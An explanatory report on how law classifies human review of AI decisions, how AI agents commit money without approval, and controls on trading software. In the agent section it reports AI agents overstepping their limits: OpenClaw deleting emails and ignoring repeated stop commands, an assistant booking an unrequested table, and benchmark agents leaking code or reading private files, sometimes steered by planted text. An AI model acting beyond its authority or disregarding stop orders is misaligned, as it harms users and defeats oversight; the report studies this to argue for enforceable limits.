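A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify than a CV-ranking tool, because classification depends on the purpose the provider describes. If the provider presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of its purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service does not help if the advertising encourages them. If the provider consistently excludes recruitment and the supermarket uses the chatbot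 to rank CVs anyway, the supermarket may take on the provider's duties.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, subject to supervision by national authorities. A provider that claims an exemption still has to register its system and name the condition it relies on. The Digital Omnibus removed the requirement to submit a summary of the provider's grounds, which made its reasoning harder for outsiders to check.

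The new law also postponed the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's transitional rule exempts systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, until their design changes significantly. The supermarket could therefore buy a tool in 2026 and use it for years without the rules applying. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

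### British and Californian rules on the reviewer

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, but it does not list what a reviewer must do.

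The careful recruiter would pass this test, and the quick one would almost certainly fail it for the 970 CVs she never opened. Failing has milder consequences for a British employer than for one in the EU, because the Act generally allows solely automated decisions unless they rely on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The employer still has to tell applicants about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. But it has fewer duties to avoid than an EU employer, so it has less reason to pretend that a person reviewed the applications.

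California's privacy regulations, whose requirements for existing automated decision tools apply from January 2027, cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The regulations define the second phrase as using the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The law firm ZwillGen explains that a system whose outputs receive meaningful human review falls outside the definition.

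This legal test comes closest to the definition of an advisory output. The careful recruiter meets all three of its requirements. The quick recruiter doesn't analyse most of the applications, so the tool replaces her judgement for those applicants. But her employer could document the first requirement with a training certificate and the third with a job description. If her screen displayed each CV beside its score, the records might make it look as if she met the second too.

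An earlier draft of the Californian regulations also covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, meaning that its output was a key factor in the decision. Under that wording, even the careful recruiter's tool could have been covered if she gave its ranking enough weight. By removing the phrase, the regulators gave companies that want to stay outside the rules a much stronger reason to use a human reviewer.

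### Colorado separates coverage from review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI delays it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about someone's job, loan, home, insurance or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The statute lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can affect the outcome.

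That phrase closely resembles the one in the EU's AI Act, and under Colorado's law, as under the Act, human review does not automatically exempt a system. ZwillGen suggests that a company might still deny material influence if a person reviews every output alongside the inputs and applies independent judgement. The careful recruiter's employer could try this argument, but it would have to explain why it bought a ranking that has no effect on its decisions.

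If the tool contributes to a rejection, the employer has 30 days to tell the applicant in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played. The applicant can then ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, here the CV, and must not "default to the system output".

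The last requirement is close to a legal ban on automation bias. A high rate of agreement with the system would not prove a breach, but an employer could test its reviewers with planted errors, as the shoe retailer could test its supervisor.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants cannot sue over a breach, because only the state's attorney general can enforce the right.

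Colorado's exclusions leave other gaps. The law doesn't cover a tool used solely to summarise information for human review, yet a summary that omits an applicant's only management job could keep them from getting an interview, just as a low rank could. The EU's draft guidelines are stricter here, because a system that filters out or hides documents doesn't qualify for the procedural exemption. Colorado also excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, which may cover software that freezes customers' bank accounts, even though a freeze is authoritative.

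### What a doctor could check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, applies a test that depends on what a reviewer could do. Under a 2016 law, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records or clinical guidelines. It must support health professionals or offer them recommendations. It must also let them independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

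The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. It expects the maker to explain the software's logic, data and limitations in terms the user can follow. It considers urgent decisions a poor fit for the conditions because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA used to object to software that gives only one recommendation, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

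The fourth condition concerns what the maker intended and made possible, so the software does not become a device just because a doctor never opens the explanation. SCHUFA's legal position, by contrast, depended on what banks did. The FDA's approach is easier for a maker to apply before selling anything, but it assumes that people who can check a recommendation will check it.

The ban on analysing images is different again, because it would cover the Swedish mammography software however thoroughly radiologists reviewed its marks. Congress in effect decided that, for images, good human review was not a sufficient reason to leave the software unregulated.

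### The same tool under each rule

The table applies all six tests to the supermarket's tool. The FDA has no authority over recruitment, so the last row treats the recruiter as if she were the clinician.

| Rule | Careful recruiter | Quick recruiter | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Unclear | Probably an automated decision | How strongly she draws on the ranking |
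| EU AI Act, Article 6 | High-risk | High-risk | The tool's intended purpose, and whether it profiles people |
| UK Act of 2025 | Not solely automated | Solely automated for the unopened CVs | Whether her involvement is meaningful |
| California | Outside the rules | Inside them for the unopened CVs | Whether she understands, analyses and can change the result |
| Colorado | Probably inside the rules | Inside the rules | Whether the ranking affects the outcome |
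| FDA's review condition, by analogy | Met if the tool shows reasons she can check | The same | What she could review |

All six concern people subject to a decision, or patients. A program that only trades with its owner's money falls under financial-market rules and contract law instead.

The results differ most for the careful recruiter. Her 50 hours of work keep the tool outside the British and Californian rules, which at least gives her employer a reason to pay for them. The same work does not change the tool's status under the AI Act and probably does not in Colorado. An employer there may decide to do only as much review as the law requires, since it must meet the other duties anyway.

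A rule that rewards real review also gives employers a reason to fake it. The quick recruiter's employer, for example, might learn that unopened CVs bring the tool within California's regulations, and change the screen so that every CV opens automatically. If she then clicks through all 1,000 in 40 minutes, she spends 2.4 seconds on each. The tool should still fall within the regulations, because nobody can analyse a CV in that time, but an investigator would have to examine the time stamps to discover how fast she worked. The employer could also add a 20-second delay for each CV, which would make the time stamps look more plausible without making her read anything.

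The FDA's condition would require even less. The tool would meet it by listing its reasons beside each score, whether or not the recruiter ever looked at them. Such a requirement makes tools easier to check, but meeting it is poor evidence of who made a particular decision.

Colorado's approach gives companies less reason to hire a nominal reviewer, because the law probably covers the tool with or without one. It also directs careful review to the people who want it. If one in ten of the 900 rejected applicants asked for a review, and each review took ten minutes, the supermarket would need 15 hours of a recruiter's time, compared with 50 hours to read every CV. The other 810 would keep the result that the quick recruiter approved with one click, including any applicants the tool had ranked wrongly who assumed a person had read their CV.

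## How an AI system commits resources without approval

When someone's own software spends too much of their money, their main protections are contract law and any limits they set before it started.

### One lamp, from instruction to payment

The manager of a small office needs a desk lamp for a new colleague. She tells an AI agent to buy one that costs at most €50 including delivery and arrives by Friday, then goes into a meeting. The firm is the agent's *principal*, the party on whose behalf it acts.

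The agent's language model reads her message and writes a plan to search three shops, compare prices and order the cheapest lamp that will arrive in time. So far the firm has used only a little computing power.

To order a lamp for a firm, the model has to write a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format that names an action and its details, such as the lamp's product number and a quantity of one. The software around the model, often called the harness, reads the request and carries it out. Searching a shop's website needs no special access, but ordering needs a credential. In this case, it is the password to the firm's account with the shop, which has the firm's card saved. The harness logs in and sends the order.

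The shop's software sends a payment request to the card company. The lamp costs €46 with delivery, which is within the card's limit of €50 per purchase, so the card company agrees to pay. The shop's software then accepts the order, and the shop receives the money a few days later.

| Step | What happens | What a person could approve at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The manager asks for a lamp | The task and the budget |
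| Plan | The model lists shops and criteria | The approach, before any order exists |
| Tool call | The model requests a specific order | The exact lamp, price and address |
| Credential | The harness logs in to the firm's account | The use of this account for this order |
| Spending limit | The card company checks the amount | A purchase above the limit, for example with a code sent to her phone |
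| **Merchant's acceptance** | **The shop accepts, and the firm owes €46** | Nothing: she can only ask to cancel or return the lamp |
| Payment | The money moves | Nothing that would remove the debt |

The firm normally has a contract once the shop accepts the order, although some shops' terms delay acceptance until they dispatch the goods. Payment only settles a debt that already exists, so if the manager blocked the card that afternoon, the firm would still owe €46.

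Approval is probably best given at the tool call, when the details are final and the firm can still back out at no cost. Approving the plan is less useful, since the details may change later. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Authorization-Execution Gap Is a Major Safety and Security Problem*, give a hypothetical example in which Alice asks for an economy flight for under $250. One agent picks a morning flight, another chooses an economy ticket listed at $235, and a booking service adds $28 in taxes and seat fees. Alice pays $263 because each program checks only its own part of the job.

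Wu and colleagues trace such failures to three causes. The instruction may be ambiguous, such as about whether $250 means the listed fare or the total. Text that the agent finds while working, such as a banner recommending business class, may influence the agent as if Alice had written it. A condition may also get lost when one agent hands the work to another. Wu and colleagues argue for checking an agent's authority while it works, not only before or after. A $250 limit on Alice's card would have blocked the $263 charge, but it would have allowed a business-class ticket at $240.

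### Instructions and permissions

The manager's €50 limit appears both in her message and on the card. The message is an *instruction*, which works only if the model reads it, interprets it correctly and follows it. The card limit restricts the agent's *permission* to spend, and the card company enforces it whatever the model does.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI alignment and safety, lost emails because she had relied on an instruction to stop an AI agent from acting without her approval. The agent, OpenClaw, can manage a person's email and calendar. In posts reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), she said she had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses the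 earlier part of a long session to make room for more. By her account, her instruction was lost in the process.

The agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked it from her phone what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she told it to stop. It kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep. She ran to the computer running the agent and, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, could stop it only by killing all its processes. The OECD incident database entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

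Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Compaction is her own diagnosis and may not be the full explanation. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she said she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find from the agent's files, but might have missed something.

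Whatever the cause, the agent could delete emails because its account access allowed it to. Yue wanted an advisory tool, but the system was agentic from the moment she connected it, even during the days or weeks when it behaved well on the test inbox. If its login had let it read emails but not change them, it could have lost her whole instruction without deleting anything. The messages she sent from her phone were also instructions, and they failed too. Killing the processes worked because it did not depend on how the model responded. The agent later apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, but this did not change what it could do.

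*EqualAI CEO* (Vogel, 2026), an article by the head of a non-profit that works on AI governance, recounts a similar misstep reported by Forbes. Jason Yeh, an investor, asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations, but it booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee.

A requirement for approval can be an instruction to the model or a control in the harness. If the manager types "check with me before ordering", the requirement works only if the model still follows that instruction when it is ready to order. If the harness holds every order until she presses a button, the order waits even if the model fails to check with her. The manager may see no difference between the two until something goes wrong. Coding agents often have permission settings that the harness enforces.

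Permissions have weaknesses too. They are often too coarse, so an account that lets an agent delete newsletters usually lets it delete contracts as well. A narrow permission gives little protection if the agent has a broader one elsewhere. OpenClaw could run commands on Yue's computer, so a read-only login would have protected her only if the agent could not reach another login with more rights. And if the harness asks the manager to approve 200 small orders a day, the evidence on automation bias suggests that she will soon approve them without reading them.

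An agent may need permission from the company whose systems it uses, as well as from its user. Vogel reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive said the bank would not let in unvetted outside agents, and that the broker Schwab was blocking unauthorised ones, even though customers had given these agents access to their accounts.

### How much an agent can spend before someone stops it

Suppose the shop's confirmation page fails to load every time the agent places an order. The agent treats each order as failed and tries again, ordering two lamps a minute. Each lamp now costs €50, for simplicity, and the manager's meeting lasts 30 minutes.

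A rough upper bound on what the firm can lose is:

**exposure = actions per minute × value per action × minutes until stopped, or the hard budget if that is lower**

Without a budget, the exposure is 2 × €50 × 30 = €3,000, and the firm has bought 60 lamps. If the card also has a total budget of €500, the card company refuses the eleventh order and the exposure is €500. The limit of €50 per purchase makes no difference here, because no order exceeds it.

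The result is an upper bound only if each figure is the highest that could plausibly occur. The firm can set two of them by having the harness limit the number of orders per minute and the card company limit the size of each order. The time until someone stops the agent is harder to predict. It includes the time to notice the problem and the time to reach a control that works. Yue was watching her agent and noticed quickly, but she couldn't stop it from her phone.

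Vogel cites a public record by the security firm Manifold of 59 incidents involving agents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. An agent may have stopped long before anyone discovered what it had done, so the 70 days don't show how long agents run out of control. Still, with delays this long, a firm should probably worry about slow errors as well as fast ones. One unnecessary €50 lamp a day for 70 days costs €3,500, more than the half-hour of frantic ordering did. If the €500 budget renews every day, it will never stop these purchases.

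A budget is a hard limit only if it covers every way the agent can commit money. If the shop lets the firm buy on account and pay at the end of the month, the agent can run up a debt without using the card. Five agents with budgets of €500 each expose the firm to €2,500 of spending in total. Trading algorithms raise the same problem on a much larger scale because they can lose millions in minutes.

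The formula fails when an action has no price, or no visible price at the time. Yeh's booking may have cost nothing when the assistant made it, so a spending limit might not have stopped it. Vogel also describes an agent that made an unauthorised call to a bank to file a complaint. An agent that emails a client's medical history to the wrong person does all its damage in one action, so it hardly matters how fast the agent works or when someone stops it.

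The harm also depends on whether the action can be reversed. The firm may be able to return most of the 60 lamps, in which case €3,000 overstates its loss. Deleted emails may be recoverable from a trash folder or a backup. But nobody can make the recipient of the medical history forget it, and the firm has no refund figure to enter as "value per action". For actions like this, the firm should consider the worst harm a single one could do. If that harm would be unacceptable, the firm should require approval before the first one or withhold the permission entirely. The harness could also hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, so that the manager can stop any she notices in time.

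### How often agents overstep in tests

In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced AuthorizationBench, a test of how often agents exceed their instructions, in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They collected 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user asked for and developed them into 286 tasks with simulated services and invented data. Each task specifies an instruction, what counts as completing it, and at least one action that the instruction does not authorise.

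Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which a user asked an agent to find out why some code would not compile and to consult an online forum. The agent posted sensitive code on the forum from the user's account and then reported the correct fix, so the run would have passed a test that checked only the fix.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on every task, each at low and high reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% in the best configuration to 26.6% in the worst, and it depended on the harness as well as the model. GPT-5.6 Sol took an unauthorised action in about 14% of runs in two harnesses and 19% in the third.

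Across the 24 configurations, how often agents completed their tasks did not correlate with how often they took unauthorised actions. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the runs they completed, almost exactly the overall rate. More reasoning did not help either, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. A firm therefore cannot use an agent's success rate to judge whether it will stick to what it was asked to do.

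In matched versions of the same tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient approved procedure (23.5%), than when someone had planted malicious text for them to find (17.6%). Protection against hackers would therefore leave much of the problem in place. In a second matched comparison, agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the unauthorised action would do direct harm.

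Agents asked the user a question before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask and may have been more cautious in those runs anyway. The simulated user was also unusually helpful, because it always replied, knew exactly what it had authorised and refused anything else. In practice, the office manager might be in a meeting, or might approve a request just to avoid dealing with it.

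The study design used by Zhang and colleagues does not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. They started from known failures, put some pressure to overstep into every task, and deliberately left the unauthorised action technically possible. Of the 286 tasks, 118 contained malicious text. Nobody has measured what share of everyday office tasks resemble those in the benchmark, but if it were only 2%, and agents never overstepped in the others, the everyday rate would be about 0.4%.

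The benchmark could also miss problems in other ways. It counts only the unauthorised actions listed for each task, and each run lasted at most five minutes, whereas Yue's instruction disappeared during a long job.

Because the access stayed open, the benchmark is most useful for measuring what instructions achieve without permission limits. In the forum task, a read-only account would have prevented the leak in every run. In another run, an agent that was supposed to find a sales target in its own workspace searched other parts of the computer and read a private finance file. Restricting the agent to its workspace would have kept the file private, however the model interpreted the request.

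### Who has to pay

In the United States, the firm probably could not refuse 59 of the 60 lamps on the grounds that no human ordered them. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under Section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual "was aware of or reviewed" what they did. The official comments explain that the intention needed for a contract comes from programming and using the machine.

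The comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the person who uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. In one example, a computer orders goods when stocks run low, and its orders count as its owner's, just as an authorised employee's would. The drafters had in mind programs that follow preset rules, but they also foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and expected courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

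The Act's special relief for individuals covers only mistakes that a person makes. If the manager herself types 10 instead of 1, and the shop's automated checkout gives her no chance to correct it, she can cancel the order. To do so, she must report the mistake promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. If her agent makes the same mistake, she generally has to rely on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake.

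The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) applied that law to trades between computer programs. B2C2 used an algorithm to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. A B2C2 director had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the exchange had too few orders for the algorithm to calculate a price. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but failed to update one of its programs, which lost access to prices from other exchanges. This led to 13 trades in which two other customers' accounts automatically bought B2C2's ether at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether. Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades.

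The court held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades, because its terms described a completed order as irreversible. It also found no mistake that could undo them. Under the common law, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. An algorithm does not know anything in this sense, so the majority looked at what its programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The court also considered what the programmer learned between writing the code and the trade.

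It is unclear how well this test would work for the lamps. The court considered it important that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Someone had chosen the fallback price, but nobody programs a language model to order a particular lamp 60 times, so its developer's state of mind would do little to explain the orders. A court might look instead at what the people at the shop knew. If they noticed 60 identical orders from a small office and kept packing lamps, the firm would have a better argument.

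A firm is unlikely to escape liability by blaming the agent itself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for misleading information from its website chatbot and rejected the airline's attempt to treat the chatbot as a separate agent. Vogel reports that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously.

European Union law leaves more questions open. It requires member states to allow electronic contracts but has no general rule on who is responsible for an autonomous system's orders, as Hacker and Holweg (2026) explain in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*. National laws fill the gap and differ on the consequences of an agent's errors. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* takes a fairly protective view of European law, under which users have to honour a contract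 only if the agent had enforceable authority and the ordering process gave a chance to review and correct the order. Hacker and Holweg would make the user responsible unless the other party acted in bad faith or the agent had evidently exceeded its authority.

Even a clear rule between buyer and seller would not settle whether the firm could recover its money from the company that made the agent. CERRE's *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* warns that existing rules barely address how consumers, agent providers and traders should share the loss from a wrong purchase. Freshfields reports that the European Commission has signalled it may build on the UN's model law on automated contracting, which generally treats a system's actions as its user's.

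A private instruction may not protect the user in Europe either. Hacker and Holweg point out that under German law, a company generally cannot rely on internal limits on a director's powers to escape a contract with an outsider. The shop likewise cannot see the manager's "at most €50" instruction, so if the agent ordered an €80 lamp on account, the firm might well owe €80.

Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system, in which an agent carries a machine-readable statement of what it may agree to. A shop that knew or should have known the limit could not enforce an order that exceeded it. They also want a list of deals that agents may not make, or may make only with extra safeguards, such as selling a company's core assets or committing it to more than about €1 million.

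A published limit could weaken the buyer's position, because a shop that can read "€50" has a reason to charge €49.99. Each order for the 60 lamps was within the limit, so publishing it would have prevented the purchase only if the statement also gave a total and the shop's software kept count.

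## Trading: from signals to automatic orders

A trading firm whose software repeats an order by mistake may have only seconds to notice, whereas the office manager had half an hour to notice that her agent was buying lamps. This is why financial regulators wrote detailed rules for trading software long before language models could make purchases. The rules also cover arrangements in which a person still approves every trade.

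### One forecast, five arrangements

Suppose a model forecasts that a bicycle maker's shares, now at $40, will rise to $44 within three months.

An investment bank could publish the forecast as research. Subscribers then decide whether to buy and how much to spend. The bank has to present its research fairly and disclose conflicts of interest, such as owning a large stake in the company, but it does not have to consider whether the shares suit any particular reader.

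An adviser who tells one client, a retired teacher with $100,000 in savings, to put $10,000 into the shares does have to consider her circumstances. If she needs the money for a new roof in six weeks, the advice is bad even if the forecast is right. EU law requires the adviser to assess whether the investment is suitable for her. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when making recommendations. The client still decides whether to invest, and only she can commit the money.

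An app could prepare the order for her: 250 shares, at no more than $40 each, valid until the market closes, with a button marked "Buy". No money moves until she presses it. The app is advisory if she can judge what she is approving, and here she can judge only part of it. She knows whether she can afford to lose some of the $10,000 but probably can't tell whether the forecast is any good. The duties that come with advice still apply if the app recommends the purchase to her, and the broker must also try to get her a good price.

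She could instead sign a mandate that lets a manager invest her savings without asking her, within agreed limits such as no more than 10% in one company. This is called discretionary management. If a human manager reads the forecast and makes the choice, the model is advisory, even though the client does not approve each purchase. If software buys the shares for 20,000 clients overnight, it is agentic. People use "robo-adviser" both for software that recommends a portfolio and for software that runs one, so you can't tell from the name who commits the money. The firm has to assess suitability in both cases, and under EU rules automating the service does not reduce that responsibility.

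Software that manages money for many clients can also be authoritative when it divides shares among them. If it tries to buy 500,000 shares but can get only 300,000 at an acceptable price, its allocation rule determines how many each client gets.

Finally, a trading firm could connect the forecast to its own account and let the software buy and sell as the forecast changes. The firm has no client to protect here, so its main duties concern the market and its own solvency.

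| Arrangement | Who decides | Who commits the money | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research signal | The reader | The reader | Fair presentation, disclosure of conflicts |
| Personal advice | The client | The client | Suitability or best interest |
| One-click order | The client, on terms the software has filled in | The client, by pressing the button | Advice duties if the app recommends the trade, a good price, possibly algorithmic-trading rules |
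| Discretionary management | The manager or its software | The manager or its software, with the client's money | Suitability, the limits in the mandate, a good price |
| Fully automatic trading | The software | The software, with the firm's money | Testing, limits on orders, monitoring |

### What Europe counts as algorithmic trading

The EU's main law on securities trading, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading in Article 4(1)(39), which Hogan Lovells' *MiFID II algorithmic trading* (2016) quotes in full. Trading is algorithmic when a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order with "limited or no human intervention". These parameters include whether to place the order, when, at what price and for how many shares, and how to manage it afterwards. The definition excludes systems used only to route orders to trading venues, process orders without determining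 any trading parameter, confirm orders or process completed trades.

Having a person approve each order is unlikely to take a system outside the definition. Article 18 of the implementing rules, whose UK version appears in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, treats human intervention as "limited" or absent if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders.

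The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reads the definition just as broadly in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), trading can be algorithmic if an algorithm determines any aspect of an order other than its routing or what happens after the trade. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* adds that trading can still be algorithmic if a person intervenes before the order goes out.

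The teacher's one-click order could therefore count as algorithmic trading by her broker, because the app filled in the quantity and the price, however long she thinks before pressing the button. In credit scoring, by contrast, careful human review may put a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The broader approach makes sense for trading, because if the app fills in 25,000 shares instead of 250, her click does not make the mistake any smaller. It also prevents firms from avoiding the rules by adding a confirmation button.

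The routing exclusion is narrow. A program that only chooses which of three exchanges receives an order for 250 shares is outside the definition. If it also splits an order for 100,000 shares into 400 smaller ones and chooses when to send each, it meets the definition because it determines quantity and timing.

Human involvement matters more for testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes algorithms that decide what to buy from algorithms that generate and submit the orders. It exempts the first kind from its testing requirements if people execute all the resulting orders without automation. The forecasting algorithm would qualify if a trader read the forecast and telephoned a broker. The exemption probably would not cover the teacher's button, because software sends the order once she presses it.

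### Limits on orders and a way to cancel them

The same regulation requires firms to check every order before it reaches a trading venue. A firm must automatically block orders whose price is outside a set range, orders that are unusually large in value or volume, and excessive numbers of messages. If the firm caps each order at $1 million and its software tries to buy 250,000 of the $40 shares, the check stops the $10 million order without anyone having to notice it.

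Firms must also count how many times a strategy has run. After a set number of repeated executions, the system switches itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With a similar control set to three identical orders, the office's agent would have stopped after ordering three lamps.

If these checks fail, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". To make it workable, the firm must be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. Cancelling does not reverse completed trades. If an algorithm has sent 1,000 mistaken buy orders and 900 have been executed, the firm can cancel the other 100 but still owns what it bought with the 900.

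Before launch, the firm tests the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its use. For every material change, the firm records who made it, who approved it and when. Once a year, it checks that its systems can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of a problem.

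The American equivalent is the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which dates from November 2010. It places the duty on brokers because they control access to the exchanges. The rule covers brokers that trade with their own money, trade for customers or let customers direct their own trades through the broker's connection. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits and erroneous orders, including duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

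### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, took customers' orders, known as "parent" orders, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS so that its customers could use a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It also reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program without retesting Power Peg, which then had no way to stop.

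A technician missed one of SMARS's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

On 1 August, 212 parent orders reached the eighth server with the flag set. Power Peg began sending child orders for them and kept sending them after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, SMARS sent millions of orders and made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each parent order. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks that it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of 74 others, so it owed shares it did not have. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions.

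The failure lay entirely in how Knight's system carried out customers' orders, which were small and ordinary. Nobody had made a bad investment decision, and the software made no forecasts.

The SEC found several controls missing:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Another part of its system had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.
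- The account in which the unwanted shares piled up had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order.
- Knight had no capital limit for the whole firm that would automatically stop new orders.
- A price check that applied to some orders did not cover those that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had.
- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

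Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up as soon as the market opened. But the monitoring screen showed trades only after they had happened, raised no alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to know them by heart. It also fell behind when volumes were high. Earlier that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

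While the orders continued, Knight's technologists tried to find the fault on the live system. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse because Power Peg was still on those servers and began processing new orders too.

Better screens would have helped, but probably not enough. The table assumes that the trades and positions built up evenly over the 45 minutes, which is only a rough approximation.

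| Time until the orders stop | Trades made | Unwanted positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1,500 | $2.5 million |
| 5 seconds | 7,400 | $12 million |
| 1 minute | 89,000 | $148 million |
| 10 minutes | 890,000 | $1.5 billion |
| 45 minutes | 4 million | $6.65 billion |

Even with an alert after five seconds, a person has to read it, confirm that it is real and find someone with the authority to disconnect the system. Doing this within a minute would be fast, but Knight would still have had about $148 million of shares to get rid of. A hard limit of $50 million on unwanted positions would have stopped the orders in about 20 seconds, even with nobody at their desk. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, so the same rate of loss on $50 million would have been about $3.5 million. The hard budget in the exposure bound for agents works the same way.

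Hard limits can also block legitimate trading. A broker of Knight's size has busy days, and a limit that is too low would cut off customers in the middle of one. This gives firms a reason to set limits high.

The market access rule had applied for over a year when this happened. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm satisfied it, after an assessment that mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked. The assessment did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive had signed the annual certification, which through a drafting error said only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC (2013) announced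 a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Language models with brokerage accounts

Power Peg followed its code. A language-model agent may also misread an instruction or act on a false news story, and since 2026 members of the public have been able to connect one to a brokerage account.

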